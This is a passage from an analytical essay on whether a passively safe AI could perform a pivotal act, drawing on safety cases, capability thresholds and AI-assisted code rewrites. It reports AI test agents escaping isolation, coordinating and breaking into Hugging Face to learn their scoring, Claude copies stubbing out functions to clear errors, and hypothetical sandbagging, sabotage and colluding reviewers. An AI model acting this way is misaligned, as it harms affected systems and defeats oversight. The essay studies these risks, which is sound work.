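Measures can also lower the yearly danger without ending it, and so may only delay a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year, and people bring it down to 2% and keep it there. That is a large improvement in any one year, but the chance of catastrophe over fifty years is still about 64%.

This is the best argument for a demanding definition, and it explains why some defenders of the term are unimpressed by delays. One of them pointed out under the "Pivotal Acts" post that a few extra years are enough only if there is a second plan for using them. The same commenter preferred acts that let people delay for as long as they need, and thought Yudkowsky's examples did this. A plan that relies on finishing very new work within a fixed number of years is easily disrupted.

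But the danger can also end without a decisive act. If the yearly risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds about 19%. Nobody could later point to the day the world became safe. For the risk to keep falling like this, safety measures would have to keep improving faster than AI becomes more dangerous, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether they would.

The two sides agreed more on this than the rest of their exchange suggests. The critic who wanted to drop the term agreed that it is worth asking "what's the implied safe end here". One can ask this about a treaty, a research programme or a series of small measures without first deciding whether any part of it is pivotal.

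### Putting a number on a delay

Arbital acknowledges that nobody would need to sort acts into pivotal and non-pivotal ones if people could put solid numbers on how much each would help, but says this is unlikely. An invented example shows what even a rough number could add.

Suppose a leading AI company delays training its next model for six weeks to work on security and alignment, and forecasters estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only three days. Each week of delay would then gain the world half a day.

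A gain of three days is far from pivotal by Arbital's standard. If dangerous capabilities were otherwise two years away, it would slow the dealer by about 0.4%, and Arbital dismisses a card that slows the dealer by 1%. A critic of the definition would agree that the gain is small, but would base that judgment on the estimated delay rather than on whether the act counts as pivotal. The estimate would also let people compare this delay with the effects of other measures, such as a longer pause or one that several companies join.

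It would be an estimate of time, though, not of risk. To turn days into a change in the chance of catastrophe, someone would have to predict what people will do with them. The company's staff would also have the whole six weeks to work on security and alignment, and that work might matter more than the three days.

We also can't multiply the figure by the number of companies. If Yudkowsky's argument about competition applies here, one company's pause may achieve little because its rivals carry on. A second pause may also achieve little, and most of the effect may come when the last serious rival stops. The combined effect could then be much larger than the sum of the separate estimates, whereas it was smaller for the ten measures that all failed against the same AI.

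## Whether a system's safety can be judged apart from what it can achieve

Whether item 7 is circular depends largely on how people find out that an AI is "safe". If testers can establish that a system is too weak to do great harm without asking whether it could save the world, then safety and usefulness are measured separately, and whether any system has both is a question of fact. If they can't, the critics who call the claim true by definition have a point.

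Developers can already make an inability argument, a documented case that a system is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful thing.

### How to show that a system is too weak

An argument that a system is unable to cause harm can form part of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments available for AI into four kinds, illustrated by reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), he may be in jail (control), or he may be able to steal the diamond but choose not to (trustworthiness). The head of the security service may also vouch for the diamond's safety (deference).

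An inability argument claims that an AI is too weak to be dangerous even if its developer published it and removed every restriction. This is very close to what Yudkowsky means by "passively safe". Arbital's theorem prover, by contrast, is safe because it is confined to a sealed chamber, and it could be dangerous outside it.

The testers first name an outcome they can't accept, such as an AI that gathers destructive power on its own. They then list ways it could happen. The AI might earn money online and copy itself from computer to computer until it had large resources. Testing this directly would be reckless, so the testers choose a proxy task, a harmless task that any system capable of the real thing should be able to do. One example from Clymer and colleagues is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs.

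If the AI fails, its developers train it on demonstrations by people who can do the task, and test it again. If it still fails, they have some reason to think that it lacks the ability rather than hiding it. Finally, they look for a margin of safety by testing it on easier versions of the task. A system that can manage only the easiest version would have to improve a great deal before it became dangerous.

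None of these steps mentions stopping rival developers. A tester could carry out all of them without having heard of a pivotal act.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to cyberattacks. It starts with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person with no technical training who uses the AI to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI would not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player searches for a string of characters hidden in a computer system. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well beginners and apprentices do with only internet search.

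The template includes "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. Developers who want to release a product may pick tasks it does badly. Someone may later find a better prompt or add tools that the evaluators never tried, so Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious pass marks. An AI might also do badly on purpose, though they thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

Goemans and colleagues point out that one step in the template is true by definition. It divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which together must cover every attack because each is the opposite of the other. This step needs no evidence, but the claim that a model cannot help a beginner with a conventional attack does. So a single argument about safety can contain both kinds of statement without anyone confusing them.

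Novel attacks are harder to rule out, because nobody can list the abilities needed for an attack that hasn't been thought of. For these, the template relies on watching for trouble after release and being ready to take the AI offline, so it no longer argues that the AI is unable to cause harm. A defender of item 7 could object that the worst things a very capable AI might do are novel too. This is a serious limit on the tests and a reason to doubt their results, but it doesn't make danger the same thing as usefulness.

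Doubts about individual claims also add up. Clymer and colleagues list six claims that a developer has to establish, including that the proxy tasks are good ones and that the testers are about as inventive as the people and AIs they are guarding against. If each claim were 95% likely to be true, and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only about 74%. A wide margin makes each claim much safer to rely on. Clymer and colleagues think that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they still want a large margin in case somebody finds a way to improve it.

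A LessWrong commenter has suggested a more demanding test, in which developers could train an AI for one dangerous ability, such as superhuman persuasion. If the AI still lacked the ability, and wasn't just hiding it, an AI of the same design and size trained for some other purpose would be very unlikely to have it.

### Which recent models are still too weak

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which capability thresholds trigger stronger security and controls on release. Governments have used a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That measure doesn't depend on whether the model could save the world, but it also provides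 little evidence of what harm the model could do.

OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for models that would present severe dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and quotes OpenAI as saying that it had no such model at the time.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are more specific. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged in September that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and held the second judgment "with some uncertainty". Later that month it treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way, and added that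 it saw no sign the model could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that it falls short of CB-2. In one exercise, teams used the model to prepare reports on difficult scientific problems, and no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But 13 of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Mowshowitz says Anthropic should make clear what score would have crossed the threshold. Critics of item 7 make much the same complaint about pivotal acts. The complaint is fair in both cases, because both tests are about the world but leave too much to the judgment of the person applying them.

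MCNAIR, which reviewed the evidence for Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to work with outsiders on new CB-2 tests and to run larger trials with people.

Another threshold concerns AI research. In June METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. This makes an inability argument harder to support, because it depends on finding things the AI can't do. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and pursued the wrong measures of success. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR again thought full automation of AI research unlikely, but was uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the model as crossing its threshold for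 AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

So developers can still call these models safe on grounds of inability, but only for some harms. The models seem unable to replace the experts behind a new biological weapon or to take over AI research completely, but they are capable enough to help with known weapons. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says it can offer Fable to everyone because of strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so the public's protection comes from those safeguards rather than from the model's inability to do harm.

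Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also makes a mixed argument. It starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, then adds claims about how misaligned they are likely to be and how well people could limit the damage. A pure inability argument would not need those additions, because a passively safe system is safe whatever its goals. The report also explains that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain.

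Whether these results support Yudkowsky depends on what counts as catastrophic harm. On the scale used earlier, *k* marks the ability needed to stop every other developer and *d* the ability needed to do catastrophic harm. If helping somebody make a known biological weapon counts, AI has already passed *d*, presumably well before reaching *k*, which is the order he predicted. If catastrophic harm means killing or disempowering everybody, as it usually does in his list, today's models are probably below both *d* and *k*, and nobody has yet seen which comes first.

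Usefulness and danger are also much harder to separate in AI research. An AI that could automate the research would be dangerous partly because it might build a more powerful successor. The same AI could probably do a great deal of alignment research, as Christiano hopes. In an exchange on LessWrong, a supporter of using AIs for safety research conceded that AIs trusted to do all of it could take over, almost by definition. He still thought people could get a lot of useful work out of weaker AIs while keeping them under control. The charge of circularity would regain some force, but only against proposed weak pivotal acts that depend on automating research completely.

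### Carlsmith's range

Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes a range of capability that he calls the "sweet spot". AIs in this range are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to handle the danger from AI, provided people can get them to do the work. But given the precautions people have taken, no attempt by these AIs to disempower humanity would have more than a trivial chance of success.

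Besides helping with alignment research, he thinks AIs could prove that important software is secure, watch for rogue AIs, design cheap tests for new diseases, or develop ways to monitor chips so that countries could enforce limits on AI development. Like Christiano, he thinks many small improvements could together achieve what a single pivotal act would, and he calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

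Carlsmith calls the opposing position the "no sweet spot view", on which AIs that can help this much will already be able to disempower humanity, whatever precautions people take. This is close to the bridge premise, since both are predictions that the helpful ability never comes without the harmful one.

Carlsmith describes each ability separately, so people could try to measure each one. To see how much an AI helps, they could measure how much vulnerable software it repairs, or how much faster safety researchers work with it. To see whether it could overpower the people in charge, they could assume it wants to and have a team of experts look for ways it might defeat the precautions. Clymer and colleagues recommend this approach for control arguments. A system that proved very helpful but clearly unable to overpower the people in charge would be a counterexample to the no sweet spot view.

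It might not be a counterexample to item 7, because Carlsmith lets people count their precautions. Write *r* for the least ability that would help radically, and *d*′ for the least ability that would let an AI disempower humanity in spite of the precautions. His range exists if

*r* < *d*′

whereas a weak pivotal act requires *k* to be less than *d*. Precautions can only make a takeover harder, so *d*′ is at least as great as *d* if both refer to disempowering humanity.

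Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 60, *d* is 50 and *d*′ is 75. Systems between 60 and 75 would be in Carlsmith's range, but all of them would be dangerous without the precautions. None would be passively safe, so Carlsmith and Yudkowsky could both be right. If *d* were 70 instead, systems between 60 and 70 would be very helpful and harmless even without the precautions. If their help was enough to end the acute risk period, they would contradict the bridge premise.

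Clymer and colleagues, who designed inability arguments, did not expect AI systems to stay harmless as they became much more useful. They consider an AI that could automate at least half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, in one of the world's ten largest economies. They think such a system would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as making enough money to survive and copy itself on the internet, so they rate inability arguments as strong evidence for today's systems but weak at scaling to more useful ones. This is the same kind of forecast as Yudkowsky's. It isn't circular, because economists can estimate the value of the work without knowing whether the AI could survive online.

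Carlsmith is unsure whether people will benefit from the range he describes. It might not exist, or developers might pass through it too fast to use it. People might fail to get good safety work out of the AIs, perhaps because they can't tell good work from bad or because the AIs sabotage it. But people can widen the range by improving their precautions, and AIs could help with that.

A commenter on the essay accepted the single scale of ability as a simplification, but doubted the idea of a highest level that a company can run safely. The most capable AI that a company could run safely if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one it would run safely in practice. This is especially a problem for *d*′, which depends on how well the staff follow their own rules. Passive safety avoids the problem, which is one reason to want it.

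### Red cars and blue cars

In item 8, Yudkowsky explains why he thinks an AI with useful abilities will also have harmful ones. Developers use a training process to search for problem-solving methods that work, rather than writing the methods themselves. He argues that the best methods, which are also the easiest to find, will solve more problems than the developers had in mind, so an AI trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones.

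Yudkowsky's claim is about whether the AI will be able to drive blue cars, not whether it will want to. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, he allowed that people might align a system to drive red cars and refuse to drive blue ones, but he doubted that ordinary training would leave it unable to drive blue ones. Fable and Mythos fit this distinction fairly closely. Anthropic built one model and put more safeguards around the version it sells to everybody, rather than building a version without the dangerous skills.

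Yudkowsky supported the argument with examples of skill carrying over from one subject to another. People design cars although evolution never gave them a part of the brain for it. The economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific fields, but GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, turned out to be more general than Hanson had expected, and more general than Yudkowsky himself had been arguing.

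The example of the cars is persuasive because colour makes no difference to driving. For item 7, he also needs the harmful tasks to be close to the useful ones, and how close they are varies by task. Finding a security flaw in order to repair it is very close to finding one in order to exploit it. Designing a vaccine overlaps less with designing a virus. Proving theorems seems far from both attacking computers and designing viruses, which is why Ngo chose mathematics as his example of a skill that might be safe.

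Yudkowsky told Ngo that skill at proving theorems might carry over to making axes and manipulating people, because people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning that their ancestors applied to stone axes and to each other. He thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics, and at the general level of a rather stupid person, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

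### Mathematics in 2026

AI has since gone well beyond what he and Ngo were discussing. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the result implies that for many optimization problems, which involve finding the best of a huge number of possible solutions, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. In November AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Arbital had classed such a proof as not pivotal. That still looks right, since the proof did not stop anybody from building AI.

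The proofs show that AI can be far better than people at some mathematics without the world ending. But this is weak evidence that such AIs are passively safe, because their good behaviour may come from training or from the restrictions around them.

Yudkowsky had imagined a shallow prover that relied on memorised patterns. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction. This suggests that the system relied on something deeper than memorised patterns, though a very wide search through shallow patterns might also find a new construction.

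For item 8, what else an AI can do matters more than which theorem it proved. A proof doesn't show whether it came from a narrow prover or from a general model that can also write programs and persuade people. OpenAI mainly builds general models, so its proof more likely came from one of those. Anthropic describes the abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2 in more detail. During testing, the model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. It also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and helped engineers move large software systems. The same model needs strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

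The red-car argument, that skill in one subject brings skill in another, predicts this combination of skills. But a general model is trained on all these subjects, so it could have the same skills anyway. If a school teaches every pupil both chemistry and French, its best chemists will often speak good French, even though learning chemistry didn't teach them French. Mythos 5.2 may be good at cybersecurity because it learned mathematics or because it read a great deal about cybersecurity, and its range of skills fits either explanation.

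### Cryptography and the Hugging Face break-in

In cryptography, though, the useful skill and the harmful one may be the same. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected.

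This weakens the idea that mathematics is safe because it is far from the physical world. In the story of the aliens' bargain, the prover could seem harmless because it had no information about people, computers or chemistry. But a system limited to mathematics might still produce a result that helped criminals read private messages, even if it had no information about what a message was.

A narrow prover might still be passively safe. Someone would have to ask it about the right problem, and someone else would have to use the answer. If people chose the theorems and the prover could only return proofs, an unaligned prover would have no obvious way to attack anybody. The danger would come from what people asked for. But a developer who offered such a prover to the public could no longer assume that every question about pure mathematics was harmless.

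In the Hugging Face incident, skills carried over between much more similar tasks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

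The red-car argument fits this incident almost exactly. OpenAI wanted the agents to use their skills on the targets in the test, and the same skills worked on a real company. It would be very hard to build an AI that could break into the practice systems but not into similar real ones. The incident also shows that isolating an AI can be an unreliable substitute for building one that lacks the skill to break in. But it doesn't show that an AI without training in cybersecurity would have picked up that skill from something else.

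The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a limited version of item 8. General models acquire useful and dangerous skills together, and where the tasks are nearly the same, training a model for one also gives it the other. Developers who want a weak pivotal act from a general model have good reason to be pessimistic. The question is still open for deliberately narrow systems, because none of these results came from an AI trained on only one subject.

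Researchers could study that case directly by training a prover only on mathematics, showing it examples of people breaking into computers, and counting how many it needed before it could do the same. Yudkowsky's complaint about an AI that drives red cars is that a few alterations would make it good at driving blue ones, and the retraining step in an inability argument is a way of making such alterations. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a network of the same size that had learned an unrelated subject, such as the structure of proteins. If the prover needed far fewer examples than the other network, skill at mathematics would be bringing it closer to skill at hacking, as Yudkowsky expects. If it needed just as many, Ngo's hope for a safe mathematician would look more reasonable.

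## Whether a safe system could do only what people can already do

A narrow prover might be useful because it could be far better than people at one subject. An AI that is no better than people at any subject might also be useful. It would be about as clever as an ordinary engineer or clerk, but it would work faster, cost less and run in many copies at once.

Yudkowsky thinks a system limited to what people can already do could not perform a pivotal act. In September 2021 he told Ngo that somebody would have to use AGI to keep the world from being destroyed, because "if it didn't require superintelligence, we could go do that thing right now". As far as he could tell, people could not do any such thing. He said a large enough act would require something noticeably better than a human at designing nanomachines, which was why he wasn't gathering the smartest people alive to do it themselves.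 The only use he could think of for a mind barely smarter than a human was to have it build an aligned AI.

Item 7 relies on the same premise. Yudkowsky argues that if people can't solve the problem now, they must be waiting for a system that can work out what they can't. This is milder than the claim in the 2022 question thread that people can do anything they can name, but both lead to the conclusion that a system no cleverer than people would add nothing.

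### Four obstacles

People can fail to do something because they can't work out how, because it would take too long, because it would cost too much, or because others refuse to go along with it. Let *K* mean that they know how, *T* that they have the time, *M* that they have the money, and *C* that they have the cooperation they need. They can do the thing only if they have

*K* and *T* and *M* and *C*

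If people can't do it, they lack at least one of these. Yudkowsky concludes that they lack know-how (*K*), but the obstacle could instead be a lack of time or money, which a system no cleverer than people could still make up for.

He gave Ngo an example in which *K* is clearly what's missing. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not very different from asking them for a hundred million. Nobody then knew how to make even one, and extra workers would not have helped.

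Smallpox was different. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but people did not eradicate the disease until the late 1970s. Although better vaccines helped, for much of that time doctors already knew how to prevent smallpox but lacked the staff, money and government cooperation to eradicate it.

Machines have often saved people time without solving any problem that people couldn't. Clerks needed about eight years to tabulate the American census of 1880. Herman Hollerith's punched-card machines sped up the next one, although clerks could have done the same counting by hand.

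One of Arbital's examples of a pivotal event also depends on speed. In it, fifty researchers run as software at 10,000 times normal speed but are no cleverer than before. This isn't a weak pivotal act, because an AI able to scan human brains and run them as software is unlikely to be weak. But it means that, by Arbital's standard, enough speed can be pivotal without extra cleverness.

### Two programs rewritten in 2026

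Programmers have known for decades how to rewrite a program in another language, but have mostly advised against it because it took a lot of work and usually gave customers nothing new. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026).

Bun is a widely used tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator describes moving it from the language Zig to Rust in May 2026 (Sumner, 2026). He reports that the old version had 535,496 lines of code and that the port took 11 days. He supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time, at a cost of about $165,000.

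He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and could not have fixed bugs or security holes in the meantime. He writes, "We never would've done that." If he is right, the AI cut the calendar time by a factor of about 33 and the human labour by a factor of about 100.

Sumner did not lack the know-how to port Bun. He had built its first version by porting another program by hand, and he organised the new port much as a team of people would. One copy of Claude translated a file, and two others looked for mistakes in the translation. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft took about two days, and none of it worked. The copies then fixed about 16,000 compilation errors and kept repairing the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests.

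In the same year, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers share code, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub moved more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, with people reviewing the changes. Toub (2026), the engineer who drove most of the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents". *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes him as saying that it would previously have taken a whole team a year or two. Engineer's Codex reports his estimate that the rewrite took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of his own time.

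Both accounts come from interested parties, since Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, and GitHub sells Copilot. Nobody ran a comparison with a team working by hand, so the savings are estimates. On 27 July, Lockwood (2026), a developer who distrusted the publicity, pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a numbered release. But Anthropic's coding tool had been running on the new version since June, and Sumner reports that his team had fixed all 19 faults they knew the port had introduced.

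These cases count against the premise even if the estimates are several times too generous, because people knew how to do the work but had good reasons not to do it until an AI made it quick and cheap.

They don't show that a pivotal act would be similar. Rewriting a program suits AI unusually well because the old program serves as a specification, as Engineer's Codex notes. Bun also came with a test suite that makes more than a million checks. Anyone designing a way to stop every dangerous AI project would have no old version to copy and no such tests to check the design.

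### Repairing the world's software

A more ambitious use of the same speed would be to find and repair security holes in all important software before attackers could exploit them. Bun's team does this for its own code. Sumner writes that after the port, the team completed 11 rounds of security review with AI. It also set up a program that continuously feeds strange inputs to the parts of Bun that interpret files. When something breaks, Claude proposes a repair and a person reviews it. By July, 100 billion of these trials had led to about 15 repairs.

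Doing this everywhere would be very useful, but it probably wouldn't be pivotal. Among the dangers in item 3 of Yudkowsky's list is an AI that breaks into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and better software would make that much harder. But he also lists an AI that pays someone to mix the ingredients of a nanosystem, and one that can treat people as "manipulable machinery". Secure software would do little to prevent either. It also wouldn't stop a rival company from training a dangerous AI on its own well-protected computers. The repairs would be pivotal only if breaking into computers were the only route to catastrophe, and few people on either side think it is.

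There is also a limit to how much an AI can speed up the repairs. Suppose engineers need 10 days to write a repair, and people need another 30 to review, release and install it. If an AI writes the repair in an hour, the total falls only from 40 days to about 30. Suppose also that attackers once needed 60 days to exploit the same hole, and AI cuts this to 6. The defenders used to finish 20 days before the attackers but now finish about 24 days after them, even though both sides have the same AI.

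Bun may already have had a delay of this kind. Lockwood counted the proposed changes from Bun's automated account that were still waiting for a decision. The number rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, about 67 a day. Some of those proposals may not have mattered much, but the AI was writing them faster than the team was dealing with them.

It is also doubtful that the models doing this work are passively safe. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, which he calls a "Mythos-class" model. A later model of that class, Claude Mythos 5.1, reached the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Skill at finding security holes is also as useful to attackers as to defenders.

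An AI that repaired everyone's software would also be dangerous because it would change more code than people could check, a problem that has little to do with how clever it is. The Bun port added about a million lines, too many for Sumner to check one by one. He read a lot of the code, but he relied heavily on tests and on reviewers that were also copies of Claude. At one stage the copies got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed and told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

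A hostile model could do something less obvious, such as planting a flaw that no test looks for, and reviewers that shared its goals might let it through. A model no cleverer than a good engineer could do this everywhere if the whole world installed its repairs. People could have several unrelated models check one another, but that is a precaution, and a system that needs precautions is not passively safe. So the rewrites are evidence against the premise that people can already do whatever takes only human cleverness, but they are not a counterexample to item 7.

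### Opponents who do not want to be stopped

One reply comes from item 7, where Yudkowsky says people can't solve the problem now because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. Nobody opposed the Bun port. Sumner's team owned the code and was fixing technical problems such as compiler errors. Rival AI developers can respond to attempts to stop them by hiding their work, lobbying governments or moving to another country. They can also use the same AI, and if both sides work 30 times faster, perhaps neither gains an advantage.

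On this account, the missing item is *C*, the cooperation of others. This is a better argument than the general premise, because speed and low cost don't make anyone more willing. But to reach Yudkowsky's conclusion, it also needs the premise that only superhuman thinking can overcome unwilling opponents of equal ability.

The codebreakers of the Second World War are an exception to that. German forces changed the settings of their Enigma cipher machines every day. British codebreakers could test a possible setting by hand, but there were too many to get through before the next change. A machine called the bombe tested them fast enough. It was harmless in itself, and it worked against an enemy trying to keep its messages secret.

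Speed helped there because the Germans were relying on a search taking too long. An AI developer who hides a data centre relies on something similar, since investigators can't read every electricity record and satellite photograph. An AI no cleverer than those investigators, but faster, might find the building. Somebody would still have to shut it down, by force or by agreement. The bombe didn't end the war by itself either, and its advantage depended on the Germans not knowing about it.

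### An international halt

Yudkowsky and MIRI now call for an international agreement to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. When Yudkowsky rejected Ngo's monitoring plan in 2021, his objection was about what countries would accept. He did not say that designing the inspections would require a superhuman mind.

Whether people can carry out a halt depends on what "can" means. Governments could do it if they all chose to, and in that sense they could have done it in 2021 as well. If "can" means that an attempt would probably succeed, people may still be unable to do it. Yudkowsky can consistently recommend a treaty that he expects governments to refuse. But people may then be unable to carry out a halt for reasons other than a lack of intelligence, and the premise in item 7 does not account for that possibility.

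AI might help with such a treaty in two ways, of which verification is the more promising. Suppose governments would sign if they could check one another's data centres, but they have far too few inspectors. A program that only sorted photographs and sales records might make up for the shortage. It could be passively safe, the treaty could stop every rival developer, and by assumption people couldn't have managed without the program. That would meet all three conditions in item 7.

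Yudkowsky might object, as he did to Ngo, that the AI does little of the work. But in the story of the aliens' bargain the AI only prints a proof, and he said he would make such a plan his priority. By that standard, an AI's part can be small as long as the plan fails without it. If governments could run the inspections anyway and the program only saved them money, the "right now" clause would exclude it.

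If governments haven't agreed mainly because each fears the others would cheat, better inspection could lead to an agreement, but it would change little if each wants to win the race. Nobody has shown that a shortage of inspectors is what prevents an agreement, so for now this is only a possible example of a weak pivotal act.

Help with negotiation looks less promising. Governments already have plenty of diplomats, so an AI's speed and numbers would add little. It might notice a compromise that tired negotiators had missed, which would count if the talks would otherwise have collapsed. But if the treaty required persuasion beyond any human's ability, Yudkowsky's warning about superhuman manipulation would apply, and the AI would not be weak.

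It's also hard to establish that people can't slow AI down without AI's help. In a discussion on LessWrong, one person wanted to slow AI down by consent and consider less consensual measures only if that failed. Another asked how anybody would know it had failed before it was too late. An engineer can estimate how long it would take to rewrite code by hand, but it's harder to tell whether a treaty is out of reach, because governments that refuse it one year may sign it the next.

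### What "right now" means

When Yudkowsky wrote in June 2022 that "we can't just go do that right now", nobody could have ported Bun in 11 days. By the summer of 2026 one engineer had done it, but only because he had Claude. His reliance on Claude matters for how we apply the clause to new proposals.

In the notation of the first section, item 7 is the claim that *S* ∩ *P* ⊆ *H*, where *H* is the set of acts that people can already perform. Suppose that *H* includes whatever they can do with the AI they have at the time. Then *H* grows each time a company releases a useful model. If somebody built a harmless AI that could perform a pivotal act, the act would enter *H* as soon as the AI was ready, so no AI that had already been built could refute item 7.

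Yudkowsky probably didn't mean this, since he writes in the same sentence that people "need to wait on AI". He seems to mean what people could do without the AI in question. Applying that standard to 2026 takes some care, because Sumner might have used another company's model if Claude had not existed. It would be simpler to ask what people could have done with the tools of June 2022.

A defender could insist on the later date and reject AI-assisted inspections because governments can already run them with today's models. But Yudkowsky also believed in 2022 that *P* and *H* have no member in common, meaning that nothing people could already do would stop every rival. If people can already carry out inspections that would make a halt work, that belief is no longer true, and governments could end the acute risk period without waiting for a more powerful AI.

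## What would count as a counterexample

Whether AI-assisted inspections could refute item 7 depends on terms whose meanings nobody has settled. People have proposed other examples of weak pivotal acts. Some of the replies were about facts, and others were about whether the examples fit the term.

### Bacteria that destroy metal

LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page lists a question from September 2024 by a user called doomyeser, who thought Yudkowsky's argument contained an error. Their example was releasing engineered bacteria that would spread around the world and destroy metal, including in computer chips. They said they knew nothing about microbiology, expected the act to kill many people, and were not advocating it.

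The asker set three conditions. The act must prevent unaligned AGI, or at least delay it for a very long time. It must not put humanity as a whole at significant risk of extinction. People must also be able to do it with technology they could develop in the coming decades. The asker added that the act need not involve AI and could be illegal, immoral and destructive.

Here "weak" describes an act that leaves some people alive, whereas in item 7 it describes the AI. An act that doesn't use an AI therefore isn't a weak pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense, even if it works. It could still refute his additional belief that people can't solve the problem by themselves, but only if they could do it now. The asker required only that they could do it within decades.

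The asker made one good point about "burn all GPUs". Yudkowsky's imaginary nanomachines have to find the chips in a complicated world, and the asker thought Yudkowsky was assuming that they must also leave everything else alone. A cruder act that destroyed the chips along with much else might take less intelligence. Crude acts also do the most damage, but item 7 sets no limit on damage.

Several people replied that the plan wouldn't work because existing organisms don't do what the asker had supposed, and because something that worked everywhere would be far harder to make than something that worked in one place. Manufacturers could also switch to other materials. One person added that bacteria able to consume every metal would kill everyone, because living things need some metals. If so, the proposal fails the asker's second condition.

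The writer of another reply thought Yudkowsky's term must by definition exclude the collapse of civilisation, "because there are multiple obvious ways which don't kill all humans". This reasoning assumes that item 7 is true and infers that collapse can't count, since counting it would make the claim obviously false. Interpreting people this way is usually right, because few speakers mean something obviously false, but here the writer took for granted the claim that the asker was trying to test.

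Only the additional belief needs this exclusion. Item 7 doesn't, because its third condition already rules out any obvious ways people have to cause a collapse. Arbital does mention side effects in its list of potential pivotal acts, where a limited AI prevents hostile superintelligences while causing only "acceptable amounts of collateral damage". But it describes this as the nice case, which suggests that a worse one might count too.

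### A plan built on proofs

In April 2022, two months before Yudkowsky published item 7, another LessWrong user took up his offer to pursue any pivotal act that needed only mathematics. The plan in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (azsantosk, 2022) starts with an AI that produces machine-readable proofs and can also solve formally defined problems in computer science. Its owners would use it to make perhaps $100 billion in fields such as finance, nuclear energy and materials science, and spend the money on an international intelligence organisation. The organisation would look for dangerous AGI research, persuade researchers to stop and help to enforce an international ban.

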